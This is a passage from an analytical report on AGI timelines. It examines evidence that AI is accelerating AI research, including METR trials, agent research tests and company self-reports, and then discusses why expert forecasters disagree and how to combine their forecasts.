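Work that used to take 100 hours included 50 hours of coding. The coding now takes 5 hours and the rest still takes 50, so the team is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8, times as fast. This is the bottleneck effect from section 6, known as Amdahl's law. The last row is even lower because research also needs experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the elasticity is 1 as in section 6, and the team has no more chips than before, its research speeds up by a factor of the square root of 1.8.

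The share of code written by AI is weak evidence about the other three. If checking the code takes people as long as writing it once did, AI can write 90% of it and save no time. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem. Claude writes over 80% of the company's code, and human review became the new bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Amdahl's law can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes the mix of work stays the same. When code becomes easier to produce, researchers can build tools and run checks they would once have skipped. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity. In one common formula,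 if code counts for a third of research, eight times the code doubles the output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.4 for an eightfold gain on a third of the work.

### Randomised trials with programmers

The most reliable way to measure how much AI speeds up single tasks is to decide at random when people may use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

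The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, when they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast. The measured slowdown is out of date, because they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust polls in which staff estimate their own productivity.

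METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

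Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide a large speed-up. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and three that each take 20 hours without it and 2 with it. All ten would take 130 hours without AI and 76 with it, a speed-up of 1.7. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial finds no speed-up. According to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the original trial also withheld important or daunting tasks. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic even for its time.

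*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's overall results. But no correction can recover data on tasks that nobody submitted. METR is considering assigning AI access by developer instead of by task. This would stop developers from holding back tasks they don't want to risk doing without AI, but it would make developers who depend on AI even harder to recruit.

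### Agents working on open-ended research

Even a perfect trial with programmers would not measure the parts of research other than programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested those parts by giving AI agents questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for chips. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

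They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed servers and running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. They did badly once those hypotheses failed. One agent had to design a detector for data that differ from what a model has seen before. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours after small tests, then used the remaining days to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

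Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. That agent used up its budget in just over two days, but otherwise failed in much the same ways.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The scores were low enough that reviewer bias probably did not decide the outcome. The choice of task is a bigger limitation, because companies may make much of their progress by improving measurable targets, and agents do better at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

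Before the experiments, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the agents would earn at least a "weak accept". Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. So in mid-2026, AI was better at the engineering than these experts had expected, but it still lacked the judgment to run a project.

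Anthropic's figures suggest that this judgment is improving. The company compared its models' choices of the next step in research sessions with the choices humans made. According to gentic.news, its best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is easier than realising after three days that the whole approach is wrong, so both findings can be true. Anthropic also put Claude's success rate on its hardest open-ended tasks at 76% in May. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a language model judged those tasks, and in their own study the AI reviewers were more lenient than the human experts.

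### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude runs the work under human supervision. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

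The rise is very fast, but the 26% is a share of the work, not a speed-up. If that share no longer took people any time, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from Claude helping people with the other 74%.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A day that an agent spends on a failed task still counts toward the total.

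Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when the overall success rate for such tasks reached 35%, agents completed fewer than 18% of these tasks without help. High-level planning also made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's "intern" can therefore do some tasks that take days, but a researcher could not rely on it to complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone.

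The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably grow more slowly than such measures.

In September 2026, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat and argued that AI's effect on research was not accelerating. The results are now hard to call flat, since success rates on tasks of two to four hours roughly doubled between March and October. His argument about acceleration is sounder, because a rising success rate doesn't show that better models are arriving any sooner. Showing that would require measuring progress itself.

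### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The best such measure comes from the METR investigation that led several forecasters to move their dates in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

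Its main estimate, the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 mentioned in section 5, uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true value could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The result depends on how METR does the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers only easily checked tasks.

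METR is confident that computing power did not cause the acceleration, because the amount used for training was not growing faster than before. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI's help alone raises the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it.

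Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is double the figure The Indian Express reports for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the poll answers as very weak evidence. They don't contradict the overall estimate, because a twelvefold gain on 46% of the work would make the work as a whole 1.7 times as fast. But the staff may be wrong, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

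#### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

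On 10 November, Anthropic changed its position and stated in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The August finding is now out of date, but Anthropic has not claimed that a model already in use has doubled the pace.

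Anthropic's interests could bias its figures in either direction. It has a reason to report a low number because crossing the threshold brings new obligations. A high number could impress investors before the listing and would support the chief executive's call for the whole industry to slow down. METR has less at stake, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Its finding is therefore less likely to reflect what the team wanted or expected to see, although the team still depended on data that Anthropic chose to share.

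### What outsiders could measure

A twofold acceleration is compatible with both a slow and a fast takeoff, depending on whether the pace keeps rising. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, it will make as much progress in the next three years as it would have made in six at the old pace. If its pace doubles again each year, it will make as much as it would have made in 14 (2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third). METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish a pace of 2 from one of 2.5, but it would distinguish 2 from 4, so another year of similar data should be enough to tell these two paths apart.

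A single new method can also make progress faster without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted results not used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four public measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A one-off improvement like this would make the trend line steeper once, while feedback would keep making it steeper. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because he thinks agents' coding ability matters more than other skills for starting the feedback.

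Another useful measure is how much human time a finished piece of research still needs. By Amdahl's law, each halving of the human share doubles the highest possible speed-up. Repeated halvings are therefore worth looking for, though they can look small when reported as a rise in AI's share, such as from 98% to 99%. If takeoff is going to be slow, the human share might stop falling once the only work left for humans requires the judgment that the agents lacked. Anyone with a few thousand dollars and help from authors with unpublished papers could detect this by repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test on each new model.

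Outsiders could also measure progress with computing power held fixed, which comes closest to testing the condition for a software explosion (r above 1). Public contests to train small language models, like the one in section 5, already fix the hardware. If agents do most of the work and each 10% improvement takes less time than the last, their research is making up for the lack of additional chips. If improvements take longer even as people add more agents, either ideas or experiments are running short. However, progress on small models may be a poor guide to progress on large ones, for the reasons given in section 6.

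All of these measures except the contests depend on seeing the newest models, and outsiders see them late. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably conclude that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the company's estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. If safety concerns delay more releases, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, public scores could level off while progress inside the companies speeds up. Companies could prevent this confusion by publishing the index score and training date of every large model they finish, including those they never release.

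## Why well-informed forecasters disagree, and how much to defer to them

Forecasters who have seen the same measurements still give dates decades apart. Sarma and colleagues note that this happens even among people with similar training in the same organisation, so different definitions of AGI can't explain all of the disagreement.

### Three forecasters and one question

In November 2023, Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI spent three hours debating in writing when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject, Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They published the exchange as *AI Timelines* (separate from Karnofsky's essay, whose longer title begins with the same words).

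They disagreed partly about how far to trust models based on computing power. Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from such models. Erdil gave a 50% chance that, in 30 years, he would think these models had captured most of what mattered. He said he would roughly agree with Cotra if he were sure of that. If the models were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

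That doubt alone can move a median by decades. Suppose the computing-power model gives a 50% chance of AGI within 13 years and 80% within 40, while the alternative gives 0% and 20%. With equal weight on each, the chance is 25% within 13 years and 50% within 40, so the median moves from 13 years to 40. Erdil said his median expressed the bets he would accept, and he gave a one in three chance that the wait would be longer than 75 years. His median therefore didn't mean that he had a particular reason to expect AGI in the 2060s.

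They also disagreed about how much it matters that AI is bad at learning unfamiliar things. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies, and neither Cotra nor Erdil expected AI to generalise that well within a few years. Erdil saw this as a main reason why AI would not replace people across the economy. Cotra thought companies could make AI good at AI research by training it specifically for that work, but she expected many small failures that would take time to fix. Kokotajlo thought these failures would soon become rarer and that AI could greatly speed up research despite them.

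Forecasters also disagreed about how much to allow for delays. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that this is no reason to expect a measured trend to slow down. He thought unforeseen problems might add about three years. The opposing view was that forecasters should multiply the whole estimated wait by some factor.

Medians can exaggerate such disagreements. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs within three or four years, while Kokotajlo gave about 50% within four. Evidence three times as likely if Kokotajlo was right as if he was wrong would have moved her from 25% to 50%.

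Kokotajlo sketched a scenario ending in superintelligence in late 2026 to find out what would change the forecasters' minds. Each forecaster estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events had followed the scenario up to a given step.

| Latest step to have happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
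| Late 2024: the model becomes a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions treat AI as a colleague, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Better products would have changed Erdil's mind only slowly, but the last step, AI doing nearly all the work of an AI laboratory, would have raised his estimate from 30% to 95%. He could hardly imagine AI doing that without being AGI. He said he might hardly raise his estimate at all if AI could do the research but not the laboratory's other work. An important disagreement is therefore whether AI that automates AI research will soon be able to do everything else.

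### How the three have moved

| Forecaster | November 2023 | Early 2025 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2027 | 2030 by early 2026, for AI at the level of top experts; earlier again since |
| Cotra | 2036 | About 2032 | No new median, but a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 |
| Erdil | 2063 | 2055 | 2045 |

The gap between the earliest and latest medians shrank from 36 years to about 15, although the definitions changed slightly. The medians moved mostly towards Kokotajlo's.

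Progress was much faster than Erdil had expected. In his typical scenario, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, and individual AI companies would earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. AI won gold in less than two years, and Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin 2026). Erdil shortened his forecast by much less than these errors might suggest. He explained in early 2025 that AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long tasks was improving only about as fast as he had predicted.

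People can update differently on the same evidence because they expect different things to happen on the way to AGI. Cotra shortened her forecast because AI was improving almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks lasting a few hours. By early 2025 her view was about halfway between her old forecast and Kokotajlo's. (The table uses the geometric mean of 4 and 13 years, about 7.) She had also expected AI assistants that shop and book flights by then, and would have moved all the way to Kokotajlo's view if they had appeared. Their absence hardly affected Kokotajlo's forecast, because he expected useful assistants only a year or two before superintelligence.

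Cotra gave the 10% figure in January 2026. She defined full automation as the point at which dismissing all the human researchers and engineers would slow progress by only a quarter. In March she still thought 10% was about right, and said that for the first time she knew of no solid trend showing that full automation would not happen soon.

Erdil said in 2023 that he would move substantially towards Kokotajlo's view if an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are similar evidence, but how much they matter depends on how closely those games resemble the ones it was trained on.

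These changes are a reason to give Kokotajlo's reasoning more weight than in 2023, but his dates remain unproven because nobody has yet shown that AI can do 99% of remote jobs.

### An organised attempt to resolve a disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether longer discussion would reduce disagreement. For eight weeks in 2023, it brought together 11 experts on AI and related risks who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They discussed the arguments and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds.

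The main question was how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, rather than when AI would surpass human abilities. At the end, the worried group's median answer was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

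The results are still relevant to timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They gave 30% and 40% chances of serious harm from AI over the next thousand years. Part of their disagreement may therefore have been about how quickly AI changes the world, though the thousand-year question also included less extreme outcomes. The study suggests that people can understand each other's arguments and still disagree, so we shouldn't expect discussion alone to produce an agreed arrival date.

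### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and working habits have to change before people can make full use of it. (Kapoor also worked on the test of AI research agents in section 7.) *AI 2027* instead describes AI taking over research inside one company, with superintelligence soon after.

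Slow adoption today doesn't help us decide which view is right. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found little effect of AI on the Danish labour market up to early 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that, but so would someone who thinks AI will first transform research inside laboratories. The table lists observations that would be more useful, and one that would not. Its predictions are inferred from the two positions, and neither group has published them as forecasts.

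| Observation | If AI is a normal technology | If *AI 2027* is broadly right |
|---|---|---|
| Human time needed for each piece of AI research | Stops falling when only judgment and slow experiments remain | Keeps halving |
| AI's ability to run a shop without help | Improves slowly, through experience in each trade | Improves soon after AI research speeds up |
| Use in hospitals and banks five years after AI can do most of their office work | Still limited | Widespread, partly because AI helps with its own adoption |
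| National productivity over the next two years | Little change | Possibly little change |

The second row concerns the gap between AI performance on tidy tasks and on messy work. Wiblin considers this one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have started to measure the gap with simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop with AI managers. These experiments are small, but they test skills that coding benchmarks leave out.

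Yann LeCun has a different objection. He thinks that today's language models lack an adequate model of the world and that human-level AI needs another approach. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of this view, in which current AI also can't invent the approach that would replace it. If the stronger version is right, automating today's research would produce better language models but not AGI. An AI system that discovered a fundamentally better method without human guidance would be strong evidence against it.

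### Acting without an expert consensus

Karnofsky argued in 2021 that it would be a mistake to wait for experts to agree on when AI will surpass human abilities, because no field of experts on that question existed. A good forecast needs knowledge of AI, neuroscience, economics, history and probability, and no job or qualification covers them all. He compared relying only on AI researchers to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. People who build a technology know part of the answer, but predicting its effects is different from building it.

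Karnofsky gave three reasons not to wait for a consensus. A field might take decades to develop, and by then it could be too late to prepare. Critics are also more likely to look for flaws in a claim once people take it seriously. Finally, someone who ignores every idea without a consensus behind it will never be among the first to act on an important one. He accepted that this approach carries some risk of self-delusion.

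These are good reasons to investigate and prepare, but they don't support any particular probability. The last one applies equally to many alarming claims that turn out to be false. Karnofsky's foundation commissioned outside reviews of several of the reports he relied on, though he recognised that the best critics might have found the subject too silly to engage with.

A group of critics who set out to find faults in his essay concluded that his probabilities were consistent with the main reports he cited, but they wanted him to explain how much weight he gave each source. They also warned that confident forecasts of early AGI could make companies race to build it and spend less on safety.

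### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord responds to the disagreement by spreading probability over a wide range of dates. In his Forethought essay, he argues that someone with a narrow range must think that equally capable people with other views are very unlikely to be right. He adds that the forecasters are themselves uncertain. The distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 overlapped considerably despite their different medians. Ord suggests that mixing them would be a reasonable approach, which section 9 examines.

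Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years.

Ord argues that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the date they prefer, in reply to the objection that such a wide range lets people ignore the evidence because almost any date seems to fit. For example, a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt.

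A broad distribution also has to change when new evidence appears. If a finding is three times as likely if transformative AI arrives within five years than if it doesn't, Ord's 20% probability of arrival in that period should rise to about 43%. He published his forecast in March 2026, before METR's November report, so anyone who adopts it now should consider whether that report contains such a finding. Keeping the same distribution regardless of new evidence would be a misuse of Ord's method.

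A stronger objection is that forecasters who disagree may not be equally reliable. A forecaster who has made better predictions or has better evidence deserves more weight. The record since 2023 favours Kokotajlo over Erdil on the pace of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about how much work will remain once AI does well on tests. This supports moving some probability towards earlier dates without ruling out late ones.

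### Who becomes an expert

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers studying it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scientists expect AGI within ten years. If half of them and 2% of the other 900 become AGI forecasters, the field has 50 people who expect AGI within ten years and 18 who don't. About 74% of the forecasters then hold a view that only 10% of the original scientists held, though nobody has learned anything new.

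According to Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, people with "long timelines" before ChatGPT saw no sign of very advanced AI within about 30 years, whereas many now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. A reader replied that this was true only in technology circles. When someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and one said "not in our lifetimes". The reader suggested that the physicists might know too little about AI, but also that AI forecasters might know too little about physics. Both seem plausible, which is a reason to ask specialists about the tasks in their own work rather than when AGI will arrive.

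Selection can explain why experts expect AI to surpass humans early, but not why the same people change their minds. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares repeated forecasts from 15 sources, mostly individuals. During 2025, several moved their dates later and only one moved earlier, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. These changes are better evidence than the dates themselves, though people who know each other and follow the same news may overreact together.

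### What company leaders' statements are worth

Like their staff, the heads of AI companies have both early knowledge and a financial interest. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that a similar level of ability would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030.

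An AI company leader's prediction that AGI is near is evidence only if the leader would have been less likely to make it had AGI been further away. Suppose a leader would predict AGI within two years 90% of the time if it really was that close, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. A listener who had put the probability at 30% should then raise it to only 39% after hearing the prediction. Leaders' claims about what their systems can already do are more useful than the dates they predict, especially if outsiders can check the claims or the claims are bad for business.

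Wiblin estimates that the AI industry will invest around $600 billion in 2026. Companies can invest heavily even if they consider early AGI unlikely, so their spending doesn't prove that they expect it, though it seems more convincing than words. For example, a $100 billion investment that would return $1 trillion with early AGI and $30 billion without it breaks even if the chance of early AGI is only about 7%. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may invest mainly because they fear falling behind, and that the largest investors often make the boldest predictions, so spending and predictions are not independent evidence.

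Some forecasters who are not chief executives also have financial interests. Fortune reported that Erdil has since joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Predicting early dates might help such a company attract investors, while predicting late ones might make its work seem less dangerous, so it is hard to say which way this interest would bias him.

People who work at AI companies may also know less about what AI can do than their jobs suggest. In later comments on the 2023 dialogue, one reader pointed out that most of them don't spend their time finding out how much work AI agents can do. Cotra replied that she deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they had practical experience and had thought carefully about the arguments. She trusted company employees less, partly because some had predicted AGI between 2020 and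 2025.

This is a sensible way to choose whom to trust, and it can lead to quite early dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* recently raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. But if Cotra adopts Redwood's view, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The same caution applies to agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use the same model. According to the AI Futures Project, one of the main differences between their inputs is whether time horizons currently double every 4 months or every 4.5.

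## Combining forecasts of the arrival date

Someone who can't tell which forecaster is right can still combine the forecasts. Three published attempts reached different answers, partly because they relied on different sources.

### Three published syntheses

Karnofsky's 2021 essay lists several kinds of evidence about transformative AI, including these.

| Evidence | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
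|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | Over 10% | Slightly over 50% | About 80% |
| Davidson's base rates | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | Over 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |

Karnofsky gave no weights, but if his conclusion were a weighted average of the three forecasts, with equal weight on the survey and the anchors, the base rates would have a weight of about 5% in the 2060 figure and 15% in the 2100 figure. A low weight is consistent with his argument, because he used base rates mainly to show that an early date needs no extraordinary proof.

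The two forecasts he relied on most have since shifted to earlier dates. By December 2024, AI researchers' 50% date for HLMI was 2042, and by early 2025, Cotra's median for the automation of remote jobs was about 2032. Repeating his exercise with those dates would probably give a 50% date in the late 2030s instead of 2060.

In 2023, Epoch AI published a more formal review. Eight of its staff rated how likely each model's assumptions were to be right and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. The table shows their average weights.

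| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Model: Davidson's base rates | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Model: past changes in economic growth | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Model: rate of important AI discoveries | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Model: simulating a human brain | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **All models** | 27% | 2089 | |
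| Judgment: Samotsvety forecasting team | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Judgment: Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Judgment: Cotra | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Judgment: Karnofsky | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Judgment: AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **All judgments** | 57% | 2045 | |

The combined dates for the models and the judgments are 44 years apart. A reader of Epoch's forum summary pointed out that their midpoint is 2067 and asked how much weight each should get. Averaging them would count some evidence twice, because Cotra and Karnofsky had already considered several of the models. Epoch AI treats the models as a starting point and the judgments as what people believe after considering everything they know.

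The combined forecast depends heavily on the weights given to the five models. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave them 0.14. The first person's full set of weights gives about a 41% chance of arrival by 2050, and the second person's gives about 16%.

Epoch AI's inputs are also out of date, because the medians from Metaculus, Cotra and the AI Impacts survey have all moved earlier by 6 to 17 years. Anyone reusing the old curve also has to rule out arrival in the years that have already passed. The combined judgments gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and 25% by 2030. If such AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, that curve alone would give a chance of (25 − 10)/90, or 17%, by 2030. Newer evidence would then raise the figure.

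The third synthesis, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, compares the year by which each of five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Todd, whose scoring of forecasts was described in section 3, wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

| Group | Year with a 25% chance | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | The year is almost over, and whether AGI has arrived is in dispute |
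| Published AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | Their 50% date moved from 2047 to 2042 in the next survey |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | 2029 by February 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | LEAP's superforecasters give about 40% by 2047, on a different definition |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Lifland, one of its leaders, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down |

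Todd put "some weight on all the groups" and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, though many experts expected it much later. In a comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, he explained that he gave little weight to the 2022 superforecasters, because they had answered before ChatGPT and had badly misjudged the growth of computing power. Leaving out the superforecasters moves the average of the five dates in the table from 2032 to 2028 or 2029.

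Company leaders did better than superforecasters in Todd's 2026 scoring, which is a reason to change the weights again. But leaders disagree with each other, and their forecasts change quickly. Tom's Guide reports that in December 2025 Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, and that by October 2026 he expected it in two to three.

### Making the forecasts comparable

Before combining forecasts, we have to choose one definition and convert every forecast to it as far as possible. When we can't convert a forecast exactly, it may still set a limit on the probability we want. HLMI, which does every task better than people, can also do office work, so AI that does office work must be at least as likely as HLMI to arrive by any given year. Karnofsky noted that his sources mostly forecast something at least as capable as the AI he had in mind, so their probabilities should be slightly too low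 for his purpose.

The same limit shows that AI researchers and LEAP's experts really disagree. The researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. LEAP's target leaves out physical work, so it should be at least as likely by then, but the LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of only about 25%. The extra requirements in LEAP's question, described in section 3, could explain the difference only if they caused a very long delay.

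The 25% comes from using the method in section 1 to remove LEAP's condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before then, so multiplying each of the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives the unconditional probability.

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
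| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% halfway between the last two rows, so the unconditional median is about 2057.

These figures are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. For example, one panellist might give a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 30% chance that it comes by 2050. A second might give 80% and 90%, and a third 50% and 50%. Multiplying the two medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the panellists' own unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are about 29%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 29%. The two results would match if the people most confident of AGI this century also expected it soonest. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

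Another reader of Epoch AI's review questioned averaging the brain-simulation model with the others, because simulating a brain is a separate route to AGI. If biological anchors give a 47% chance of reaching AGI by 2050 through ordinary AI, brain simulation gives 25%, and the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. Averaging gives 36%, which is lower than the chance for ordinary AI alone. The routes are probably not independent, since progress in AI would help with brain simulation, so the true figure would be somewhat below 60%.

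### Allowing for deliberate slowdowns

Several forecasts are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) assumed for their August forecasts that developers go as fast as technically feasible. The group's November forecasts have a similar condition. To remove such a condition, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how much it would delay AI.

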